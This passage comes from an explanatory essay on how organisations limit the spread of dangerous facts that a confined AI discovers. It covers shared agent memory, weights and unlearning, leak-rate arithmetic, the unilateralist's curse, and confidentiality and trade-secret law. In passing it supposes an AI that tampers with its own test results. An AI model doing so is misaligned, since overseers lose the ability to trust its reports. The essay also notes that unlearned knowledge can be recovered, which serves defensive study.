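Those notes usually stay until someone clears them, and nobody has a personal interest in doing so. Anyone who can give instructions to an agent that reads the notes can, in effect, read them too. A colleague with no permission to open the file can still ask a scheduling agent why the project changed libraries. Jarin and colleagues warn that a weakness in one agent can expose the memory that all the agents share.

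Deleting the notes may not remove every copy of the line, because another agent may already have copied it into a code comment, a progress report or its own summary. It is safer to check what a person is allowed to see before an agent retrieves anything on their behalf, as the title of *Authorization Before Context* (2026) suggests. Once the flaw is in an agent's context, the organisation is relying on the agent to show the sort of discretion that GPT-5 showed with the financial aid office.

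Permissions on individual notes can also fail to protect what an agent can infer from several notes together. One note might say that the team has stopped using a library, and another that it has sent an urgent private report to the maintainers. A colleague who is allowed to see both notes, or an agent that reads them, can guess that the library has a security flaw. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a benchmark of privacy risks across sessions, describes this problem in its title.

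### The weights, and facts that nobody stored

Ordinary conversations don't change a model's weights. A fact gets into the weights when a developer trains the model on text that contains it, and it stays there as long as anyone has a copy of the model. Anyone who can use the model can try to extract the fact. If the developer has released the weights, that includes people the developer will never know about.

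A model's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, so there is no single entry to delete. Turning off Claude's training setting stops Anthropic from using a person's chats in future training, but the data stays in models the company has already trained. Jarin and colleagues cite draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which says that erasing personal data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

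The compression flaw is a different problem because it was probably never in the weights. The AI found it by applying a general understanding of how programs go wrong, learned from a great deal of other code, to the library's code, which anyone can download. Deleting the logs, the memory and the shared notes removes only the result, and anyone with the library's code and access to the AI could use them to find the flaw again.

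How easily a colleague could get the result again depends on how often a run succeeds. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, a colleague who asks once will almost certainly miss it, but a team that automates a thousand runs has about a 63% chance of finding it. The employer's deletions may therefore delay rediscovery by weeks when the problem is hard, but they achieve almost nothing when it is easy.

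Deletion can work for a fact that the engineer typed in. Suppose the engineer mentioned that a certain hospital runs an old version of the library on its ventilators. The AI could not work that out, however skilled it was with code, so deleting every copy would remove the fact, provided that nobody had trained a model on the conversation. Before relying on deletion, an organisation should ask whether the AI could get the fact again from its training and whatever a user might give it.

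The employer can test this by starting sessions with no stored memory, giving the AI the library's code each time and counting how often it reports the flaw. The engineer should run the test, because it would reveal the flaw to anyone who didn't already know about it. Each successful run also creates a new log to delete.

### Comparing the remedies

Short retention works best for facts that someone gave the AI, and it doesn't protect facts that the AI can derive again. Its only major drawback is that it removes the ability to investigate later.

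Some experimental evidence supports keeping a separate memory for each project. Mireshghallah and colleagues held the number of useful facts in GPT-5's memory constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. Violations rose steadily, while usefulness stayed flat. A supplier's letter is much less likely to mention the flaw if the assistant writing it has never had access to the security project's memory. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) studies a milder form of separation, in which the software groups a single memory by subject, and notes that earlier work had not examined whether such grouping affects privacy. Even if grouping helps, the flaw still enters the context whenever the whole memory is loaded.

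If the AI can derive a fact again, the main way to protect that fact is to limit who can use the AI, but this also blocks useful work. An employer might narrow the limits by having the AI refuse all questions about the compression library, but a colleague who sees it answer questions about every other library will wonder what is wrong with that one. A rule that only the security team may search for flaws gives away less, because it would make sense even if the AI had found nothing.

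Unlearning targets facts in the weights by changing a trained model so that it no longer shows them. Researchers have recovered knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have removed, so a model that fails a quiz on a subject may still have the knowledge. Unlearning may still be useful in a confined setting, where the users are mostly colleagues asking ordinary questions and the organisation can watch for anyone trying to undo it. It is much weaker protection when a model's weights are public.

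A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of tampering intended to give them the missing knowledge. That was more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But these models were small by current standards, and a larger one might piece together more of what the filter removed.

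Filtering has two other limits. It has to happen before training, so it can't help with a fact that someone recognises as dangerous a year later. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that appeared in their context, for instance through a search tool. If a scientist gives such a model a folder of restricted papers, the filter no longer protects much, and the organisation has to rely on controlling the folder.

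Neither unlearning nor filtering suits the compression flaw. To stop the AI from finding the flaw again, a developer would have to remove its understanding of how programs fail, which it also needs to write safe code and repair the library. Both methods suit the harmful protein better, since most users don't need detailed knowledge of dangerous biology. But people who design vaccines or screening software may need a model that has that knowledge.

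### From publication back into training

What insiders publish can end up in the training data of later models. Suppose the maintainers fix the library and the engineer, with permission, posts an account of the flaw that includes the exploit code. AI developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so a model trained the following year may be able to explain the exploit to anyone, even though the confined AI's logs were deleted long before. Most users will have installed the fix by then, but the hospital that put off its update may not have.

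Publishing the protein design would be worse, because no update would make it harmless. Wittmann and colleagues put their redesigned sequences in a restricted archive, which makes them less likely to end up in a training set than if they were on the open web. Authors who publish openly can ask developers to exclude a document from training data, and some put a distinctive string of characters in the text so that developers can find it. The string only helps if developers look for it, and people who quote the document will probably leave it out.

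A fact can also reach a training set without anyone publishing it. The engineer, still worried at home, might describe the flaw to Claude from a personal account and ask how serious it is. If the account's training setting is on, Anthropic may keep the conversation for up to five years and train on it. The company says it removes identifying details from such data, but that wouldn't necessarily remove the description of the flaw.

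## Deciding how many people to tell

The engineer who describes the flaw to Claude from a personal account is worried and wants a second opinion. They mean no harm, so an employer that plans only for spies and thieves will miss this kind of disclosure. The employer needs some idea of why people pass secrets on before it decides how many people may know about the flaw.

### Anger, worry and gossip

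Moral anger is one common reason people reveal secrets. *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets* (Salerno and Slepian, 2022) reports nine studies of when people reveal others' secrets. In the first, 149 online volunteers imagined that a friend had a significant secret and begged them not to tell anyone. Of those who imagined a secret they thought morally wrong, 34% said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14% of those who imagined a morally neutral secret.

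Two later studies asked about real secrets. Participants read a list of 20 behaviours, including theft, drug use, doing badly at work and planning a surprise for someone, and said which ones they had learned someone was keeping secret. In one study, they had passed on 30% of 2,064 secrets. In the other, which covered only secrets confided to them directly, they had passed on 26% of 1,843. Participants who felt outraged by a behaviour, and thought exposure would be a fitting punishment, were more likely to have told someone. But in the study of confided secrets, participants were not significantly more likely overall to have passed on immoral ones. Salerno and Slepian suggest that people also feel more obliged to protect a friend who confides something serious.

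These percentages are a poor guide to how often trained staff talk. The participants had signed nothing and had no job to lose, and telling a single person counted as revealing the secret. The studies also covered no fixed period, so the percentages can't be converted into a yearly rate. The findings about outrage probably apply to staff better than the percentages do. An exploit for a compression library is unlikely to anger staff, but a report that the AI tampered with its own test results might, especially if the employer is telling customers that the system is safe. In one of the hypothetical studies, people were more willing to reveal a misdeed that had gone unpunished than one that had already been punished. Staff who see managers dealing with an incident may similarly feel less need to expose it, although the participants in these experiments weren't judging an employer.

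Keeping quiet can also be a strain. Earlier research cited by Salerno and Slepian found that the more people feel they have to keep someone else's secret, the more it burdens them. If the engineer and one manager are the only people at the company who know about the flaw, the engineer can discuss it at work only with that manager, which may be why the engineer turned to Claude. An employer can reduce that strain with little effort by naming a person whom insiders may talk to.

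Hart and colleagues found that people who divulge someone else's secret often look bad to observers, even observers who call it the right thing to do, according to George Mason University (2024). Their series of studies included one of 332 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Fear of this disapproval presumably discourages gossip, but it may also discourage an employee who has a good reason to warn somebody.

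### Instructions to forget

An employer that has told too many people probably can't undo this by asking some of them to disregard what they learned. Judges regularly make the same request of jurors who have heard inadmissible evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and the instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. An earlier review by Lieberman and Arndt, quoted in *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), concluded that such instructions are relatively ineffective at best and may make jurors pay more attention to the evidence.

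Insiders mostly have to avoid repeating a fact, which is probably easier than ignoring it, as jurors must. But people also disclose facts through their actions, as when the engineer removes the library from the family computer. Confidentiality training teaches people what they may say, and there is no obvious reason it would make them better than jurors at acting as if they knew nothing. So someone who moves to another project still counts as an insider.

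Jurors seem to follow instructions to disregard evidence better when they think the evidence is unreliable than when the judge has excluded it on a technicality. This suggests an employer should explain why a fact is sensitive, since "the maintainers have no fix yet" is a better reason for silence than "company policy".

People also forget where they learned things. In 1989, the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups take turns naming members of a category, then asked each person to recall their own answers and think of new ones. In roughly 3% to 9% of cases, people gave someone else's earlier answer as their own or as new, even though they were trying not to. Learning about a dangerous flaw matters far more than naming members of a category, so an engineer is unlikely to forget the night they found one. But the source of smaller details is easier to forget. A year later, the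 engineer may believe that a useful way of prompting the AI came from a conference talk.

This matters for any rule that lets people share whatever they could have learned elsewhere. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes such a rule for AI safety researchers. If a colleague tells them something and considers it dangerous to spread, they should keep it secret even if they think the colleague is wrong, unless they already knew it or later discover it through their own work. The author concedes in a footnote that someone who knows a secret can half-consciously steer their research towards rediscovering it. A dated note of what each insider learned, and from whom, would settle some of these cases, but it would need as much protection as the secret.

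### The chance that at least one person discloses

An employer can't predict which insider will talk, but it can work out how the risk grows with the number of people. Suppose that each insider discloses the fact at an average rate of *r* times a year, and that this rate doesn't change. In a very short interval of length *d*, the chance that one person stays quiet is 1 − *rd*. Multiplying these chances together over *t* years gives exp(−*rt*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If *n* people act independently, the chance that they all stay quiet is exp(−*nrt*). The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore:

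P = 1 − exp(−*nrt*)

An *r* of 0.01, chosen only for illustration, means that each person who knows the secret has about a 1% chance of disclosing it each year. Over two years, the chance of at least one disclosure is 63% for a group of 50, 39% for a group of 25 and 18% for a group of 10.

Removing people from the list helps most when the list is short. Cutting it from 20 people to 10 nearly halves the risk of a leak, while cutting it from 400 to 200 only lowers the risk from 99.97% to 98%. An organisation that has already told hundreds of people will probably do better to prepare for a leak than to debate a few more names.

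The formula multiplies the number of people by the time they must keep the secret, so doubling either has the same effect. If fifty people must keep a secret for three months, there is a 12% chance that somebody discloses it, which is lower than the chance for ten people over two years. The employer can therefore tell more people about the compression flaw if the maintainers will have a fix out by the summer. The protein design has no such end date, and even if only ten people know about it, there is an 86% chance that somebody discloses it within 20 years at the same disclosure rate.

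When the size of the group changes, the employer should count person-years. Ten people who know for two years contribute 20 person-years, and 20 more who join for the last six months contribute another 10, which brings the risk to 26%. Briefing the newcomers a year before the end would have doubled the risk they added. The employer should also count everyone who actually knows, including the maintainers, the professional reviewers who checked the report, the administrators who can read the logs and perhaps a spouse.

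### Grimes's estimate from exposed conspiracies

That whole calculation depends on *r*, which hardly anyone has tried to measure. The best-known attempt is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), in which a physicist set out to show that large conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, are implausible. He used three real scandals that came to light to estimate how prone the people involved were to leaking. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI forensic laboratory's use of unsound methods that helped to convict innocent people.

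For each case, Grimes estimated how many people were involved and how many years passed before exposure. He assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then, and used that to calculate a minimum rate per person. The last column below applies his rates to the group of 50.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Minimum yearly rate per person | Chance that 50 people disclose within two years |
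|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 | 0.04% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | 0.04% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 2.4% |

The highest of these rates is about 60 times the lowest, and the illustrative rate of 0.01 is about 40 times the highest. Grimes calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure at the lowest rate, but only about 42 could at the highest. An employer could therefore justify a list of almost any length by choosing a rate from this table.

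The rates are low mainly because Grimes counted so many people. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. He chose large totals to show that secrets would get out even under assumptions that favored the conspirators. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the same arithmetic would give a rate 100 times higher. An employer needs a realistic rate, because one that favors secrecy would make the employer overconfident.

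The choice of cases pushes the estimate the other way. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three conspiracies came to light, and that nobody can count the ones that never did. If nine similar secrets stayed hidden for every one that insiders exposed within six years, the true rate would be far lower than the exposed cases imply. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his other assumptions outweigh it, which nobody can check without a list of successfully kept secrets.

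Hagen also doubts that the three cases belong together. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so the study was hardly secret in the usual sense. The FBI laboratory scandal was routine misconduct, while Snowden's disclosure took careful planning and enormous personal risk. The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen discusses, points out that the people who exposed these scandals had not taken part in them. Peter Buxtun worked for the US Public Health Service and learned about the Tuskegee study through his job. Frederic Whitehurst reported other people's misconduct in the FBI laboratory. The people most likely to expose an employer's secret may therefore not be on its list.

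"Disclosure" also means very different things in these studies. Salerno and Slepian counted a secret as revealed if a participant had told one person, while Grimes counted only exposure on the scale of a national scandal. Hagen observes that a secret told to a relative may go no further, and that even public confessions often fail to convince people. Telling one person about an exploit is more dangerous than confessing a secret to them, because they can test the exploit. The disclosure rate that matters for the flaw is therefore probably somewhere between the rate of telling a spouse and the rate of telling the public, and neither kind of study measured it.

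### The correction, and the problem of independence

Grimes used a slightly different formula from the one above. His yearly rate of exposure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the chance that at least one of *N* people leaks during a year, where *p* is each person's chance. This is almost the same as *nr* for small groups and low rates, but it can never exceed one a year, however many people know. His hoaxes with hundreds of thousands of participants therefore all take more than three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. With *nr*, the 411,000 people he assigns to a faked moon landing would reach that chance in less than two years. For the 50 insiders at the illustrative rate, his formula gives a 55% chance of exposure over two years instead of 63%.

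The original paper also contained a mistake about groups that shrink. It multiplied the time elapsed by the current rate of exposure, so as conspirators died, the chance that the secret had *ever* come out appeared to fall. In one example, it peaked at 38% after 29 years and then declined, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. Readers pointed out the error in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and one asked whether much of substance remained without it. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the multiplication with a running total of the rate over time, which amounts to counting person-years. He maintained that his conclusions stood because they concerned groups of constant size, which the error did not affect.

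The correction left the assumption of independence in place. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, states this assumption and also assumes that the process is memoryless, so that someone who has kept quiet for ten years is as likely to talk tomorrow as someone who learned the secret this morning. But colleagues share managers, grievances and news, so if the secret is an incident that appals one of them, it will probably appal several.

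Suppose that half of an employer's secrets are dull, with a yearly disclosure rate of 0.001 per person, and half are outrageous, with a rate of 0.019, so the average is still 0.01. If fifty people know a secret, the chance that at least one of them discloses it within two years is 10% for a dull secret and 85% for an outrageous one. The average of these risks is 47%, lower than the 63% the simple formula gives, but an employer with an outrageous secret still faces the 85% risk. An employer should therefore consider which kind of secret it has before deciding how many people to tell.

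Because the rate is so uncertain, the formula is a poor way to predict a leak, but it is better for comparing lists. As long as the total risk is small, doubling the number of people or months roughly doubles the risk, whatever the true rate.

### Five careful people and one disclosure

Careful selection can reduce gossip and carelessness, but one problem would remain even if every insider were discreet and well-intentioned. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a situation in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides by their own judgement. If the action would be harmful, most will see that and refrain. But the harm occurs if even one person overestimates the action's value and takes it, which is more likely in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the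 unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

Suppose five insiders know about the flaw and each must decide whether to warn the public before a fix exists. Let the true value of the warning be −1, meaning it does more harm than good. Each person estimates this value with an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person issues the warning if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and happens 16% of the time. The chance that none of the five makes such an error is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one issues a harmful warning. With ten people, the chance is 82%.

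The five people have no grudges and no bias towards talking, and their average estimate is right. Training that made each more loyal would not help unless it also made them better judges or less willing to act on their own judgement.

This model also assumes independent errors. If the five always discussed the flaw and so made the same mistake, the chance would fall towards 16%. But their shared estimate could still be wrong, and none of them would notice.

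Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias, and describe three ways to do it.

The members of the group can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is of limited use for secrets, since the dispute may be about whether to tell more people. People can also still disagree after a full discussion.

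The people who know the facts can instead correct their own estimates without consulting anyone. Each person asks what they would believe if they alone favoured disclosure and all the others had considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people when an action is as likely to be good as bad before anyone assesses it. With two people, each should act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54, and with four, at more than 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do the full calculation in practice.

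People can instead keep their own opinions and let the group, or one member of it, decide what to do. They might use an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, or they might follow an existing law or custom or take a majority vote. If they can't meet, each person can estimate how a vote would probably go.

The table compares these rules for five people under the same model. It gives the chance that each rule leads to a disclosure when disclosure is harmful (worth −1) and when it is beneficial (worth +1). The last row adds a requirement for unanimous consent.

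| Rule | Harmful disclosure goes ahead | Beneficial disclosure goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above 0 | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One named person decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does well because one person's error rarely changes the result. Requiring unanimity prevents nearly every harmful disclosure but also blocks most beneficial ones. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any one member can veto an action. Conjecture's policy gives every project member a veto over publication, and in this model a team of five would block a worthwhile publication 58% of the time. That rate may be acceptable for a protein design, which nobody can retract once it is published, but it seems too high for a warning that hospitals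 need.

### When the lone discloser is right

An obvious objection is that some of the most valuable disclosures in history came from people whose colleagues disagreed with them. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most people cleared to read the papers presumably thought nobody should leak them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity.

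They reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right and forget those who did damage. They add that the outcome of a vote depends on who can vote, and the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. Even if history has rewarded people who acted alone, that may be because most people were too deferential, and the curse happened to move them closer to the right amount of independence. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) similarly suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires, so anyone who deliberately conformed more would overcorrect.

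One historical case supports both sides. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by one account set off the British bomb project. He had acted carefully and for good reasons, but he later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, because he decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

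In a confined setting, a vote among insiders is less reliable because the employer chooses and pays them and usually has an interest in their silence. If five of its engineers vote to keep quiet about an AI that tampered with its tests, they may all be biased in the same direction, which would make the 3% in the table unreliable. The people who bear the risk also have no vote. The case for deferring to the group is therefore fairly strong when the fact is an exploit and the employer has nothing to gain by hiding it. It is weaker when the fact would embarrass the employer, however well the law protects someone who speaks up.

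Bostrom and colleagues allow that a wider group might vote. An employer can't poll the public about a secret, but it can give a deciding vote to someone who is cleared to know it, works outside the project, and wouldn't lose money if the news were bad.

### What a short list costs

Both calculations favour telling fewer people. Many organisations already follow a need-to-know rule, under which each person learns only what their task requires. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a strict version called "information tenting", which greatly reduced the number of employees who could see its work on new algorithms and products. While the company was developing its o1 model, known internally as Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. One person told the newspaper that people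 had access to either everything or nothing, but that access had since become more selective.

OpenAI tightened its security largely to prevent theft by competitors and foreign spies, so the report doesn't show how tents work for information that could hurt the public. It does illustrate a practical difficulty, which is that asking a colleague whether they are in the Strawberry tent reveals that the tent exists. This does little harm when the name is meaningless and everyone knows that the company builds new models, but a name like "compression library tent" would give away the most useful detail.

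Short lists also cause people to do the same work twice. Suppose another team at the employer uses the same library and, not knowing about the flaw, asks the confined AI to check the code. That team may spend as much as the first did to find the same flaw. The employer left these engineers off the list to limit how many people knew, but now they know too, and nobody has told them that the finding is sensitive or how to handle it, so they may discuss it in an open channel before anyone can stop them. The employer could avoid this by having every request to search for flaws go through one coordinator who knows what the AI has already found.

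Errors are also harder to catch when fewer people read the report. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each reader has a 10% chance of noticing that the proposed fix leaves part of the flaw open. The chance that at least one reader notices is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, the same form as the chance of a leak. Ten readers would catch the error 65% of the time, 25 would catch it 93% of the time and 50 almost always. Going from 10 readers to 25 adds 28 percentage points to the chance of catching the error and, at the illustrative leak rate, 21 points to the chance of a disclosure over two years. Going from 25 to 50 adds only 7 points to the chance of catching the error and 24 to the chance of a disclosure.

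With these guesses, the employer should stop at about 25 people, but other guesses would give a different answer. More generally, the first few readers contribute the most, particularly if they know different things. Fifty protein designers might all have missed what Greg McKelvey, who was thinking about security, noticed in an early paper on AI and DNA screening. One reader from another field may contribute more than ten from the same team, while adding only a tenth as much risk.

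The most serious drawback of telling fewer people is that fewer can object. Two of the scandals that Grimes used to estimate his leak rate are examples. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about the laboratory's methods, most of them between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. People had raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, several years before Buxtun's disclosure helped to end it in 1972. If a strict need-to-know rule had kept both men from learning what their colleagues were doing, the secrets and the harm would have lasted longer.

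*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* describes a similar problem among researchers. If people can't trust one another with dangerous ideas, each group will talk only to those who already agree with it, and nobody will hear why they might be wrong. Likewise, a small team with access to the sensitive facts may come to share a view of what the AI can do, or of how dangerous the flaw is, that an outsider would quickly question.

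An employer can keep most of the benefit of a short list by adjusting its length to the kind of fact. Very few people need to see the exploit, and hardly anyone needs to see it in order to object. The maintainers need the code, while the engineer's colleagues need only an instruction not to build anything new on the library, and someone to ask if that causes a problem. If the AI has tampered with its test results, the list should be longer and should include people with no stake in the project, such as a safety lead from another team and a member of the board. Including them increases the risk of disclosure, but one of them may be the only person willing to say that the employer should tell its customers.

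## Rules that bind the people who know, and where they stop

Eight months after the overnight run, the engineer accepts a job at a rival laboratory. The engineer knows about the flaw in the compression library, the prompts used to find it and several training methods that the employer tried and abandoned. The employer can close the engineer's accounts on the last day, but the engineer will still remember all of this.

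Employers and governments try to control such knowledge with contracts, lawsuits, paid leave, searches and, in a few fields, prison. Most of these work by threatening a penalty. They may deter someone tempted to sell a secret, but they do less to stop someone who is careless or believes that speaking up is right.

### Confidentiality agreements

An engineer who signs a confidentiality agreement promises not to share or misuse certain information. The agreement prevents some disclosures by making clear what to keep quiet about, and it gives the engineer a polite way to refuse a curious friend. After a disclosure, the employer can dismiss the engineer, sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure.

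Those remedies are weak when the fact is dangerous. No engineer could pay for the damage if criminals used the flaw against banks and hospitals, and suing would publicly confirm that the flaw is real. If 25 people knew about it, the employer may never prove who talked. The agreement also binds only the people who signed it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled for a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had played no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. A journalist who receives a leaked secret may have a similar defence.

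Some agreements fail because they demand too much. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe the exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to promise never to disparage the company, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

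In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories offered few details. Readers couldn't tell whether they had nothing more specific to report or weren't free to say more.

### Residuals clauses

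When two companies work together, one of them may ask for a residuals clause in the confidentiality agreement. Residuals are whatever its staff still remember without looking at notes or files, and the clause lets them use that knowledge in later work. It usually excludes anything a person memorised on purpose and gives no rights to patents or copyrights. Companies ask for it because they can't monitor their engineers' thoughts and don't want a lawsuit whenever someone has an idea that resembles a partner's.

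In a confined setting, such a clause exempts some of the most dangerous facts, because they are easy to remember. Anyone can remember a library's name and which type of file it mishandles, and a skilled attacker could start from there, even though hardly anyone could memorise several hundred lines of exploit code. A test score is even easier to remember. People may also sincerely misremember which ideas were theirs, as Brown and Murphy's experiments on borrowed ideas suggest.

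An employer can refuse the clause or list the sensitive facts that the clause doesn't cover, although the list would need protection too. It should also specify that "memory" means human memory, because a partner's AI assistant may save details from a shared meeting, and the partner might later claim that the assistant was only remembering them.

### Trade secrets and inevitable disclosure

A company can sue over a trade secret even without a contract. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A court can award damages or order someone not to use the information, and a thief can go to prison for up to ten years. The law works best against people who copy files, because copying leaves evidence. Anthony Levandowski, who downloaded thousands of files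 before he left Google's self-driving car project, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020.

Trade-secret law suits the employer's training methods much better than it suits the flaw. The employer doesn't plan to profit from the flaw and has already reported it to the library's maintainers, so a court might doubt that it is a trade secret. The law also lets anyone work out a secret independently, so another laboratory would not be stealing the flaw if its own AI found it by reading the same public code.

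Courts have disagreed about what to do with a former employee who has copied nothing and promises to keep quiet. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its prices and its plans for the coming year. In November 1994, he left for Quaker Oats, which sold the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but had not promised not to work for competitors.

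In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept Redmond, who had left PepsiCo, out of his new job working on Gatorade until May 1995. The judges reasoned that unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he could not make decisions about Gatorade without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. Lawyers call this reasoning the inevitable-disclosure doctrine. The judges also noted that he had been less than candid with PepsiCo about his move.

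A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at a lock manufacturer, had joined a direct competitor. He too had signed a confidentiality agreement but no promise not to compete. The court objected that the doctrine would in effect add that promise to his contract after he had left, without his consent. California has refused to enforce most promises not to compete since the nineteenth century. Its employers can still sue someone who takes or threatens to take a secret, but they can't keep a person out of a job just because of what they know.

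The Defend Trade Secrets Act is similar to California law. Under the Act, a federal judge may not bar anyone from taking a job, and may restrict what the person does there only if there is evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, not just because they know one. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so many of the people who know how the leading models work can move between laboratories with that knowledge.

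Even the Chicago court's approach would mostly protect commercial secrets. An engineer who plans training runs for a rival could hardly ignore what they remember about which methods failed. But the same engineer could do that job for years without using the compression flaw, so its disclosure isn't inevitable in the *PepsiCo* sense.

### Paid leave before a new job

An employer can also try to delay the move. Under a non-compete agreement, the employee promises not to join a rival for a set period. On garden leave, which is common in Britain, the employee stays on the payroll during the notice period but does no work. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain.

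Unlike a threat of damages, a delay imposed by a non-compete or garden leave can prevent a rival from using the knowledge while it is most valuable. If rivals would discover a training method within nine months anyway, keeping the engineer away for six months removes two-thirds of the advantage. A six-month delay achieves almost nothing for the protein design, which may never become safe to disclose. A delay also doesn't stop a person from talking to a spouse, a friend or a journalist, and someone at home on full pay has plenty of time to do so. In California, an employer generally can't enforce a non-compete, and a person on garden leave can resign.

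### Searching devices

Employers can prevent some copying by making people leave their phones outside the confined setting, blocking removable drives and recording what staff print. These measures stop someone from photographing an exploit on the screen, but that person can still describe it later.

Searching a phone later is a different kind of measure because it can only find what has already happened. A search can identify someone who sent a file, but it can also expose medical details, private quarrels or a confidential report to a regulator. The law may protect such a report, so phone searches are risky for the employer too. Anyone who plans to disclose something and expects a search can speak in person or use another phone, so searches are most likely to catch people who didn't think they were doing anything wrong.

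### State secrecy and the hydrogen bomb article

Governments can imprison people who reveal official secrets, and they can control what former staff publish. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency, although his contract required him to. In 1980, the US Supreme Court gave the government all his profits from the book, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that it contained no classified information.

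Snepp had agreed to those terms. Governments have a much harder time silencing people who never held a clearance and worked out a secret for themselves. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, was about to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government asked a federal court to block the article under the Atomic Energy Act, which defines restricted data as all data on the design of nuclear weapons, with no exception for what private citizens discover. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret".

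Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also weighed the serious damage he would do to freedom of the press by wrongly stopping the article against the possibility that wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war.

The order lasted six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, included similar information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

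The appeals court never decided whether the government may suppress a secret that someone works out from public sources. In practice, a court order against one magazine couldn't stop other people from reaching the same result, and by going to court the government told every reader that Morland was close to right. Delaying publication might still have been worth it if nobody else had been near the answer.

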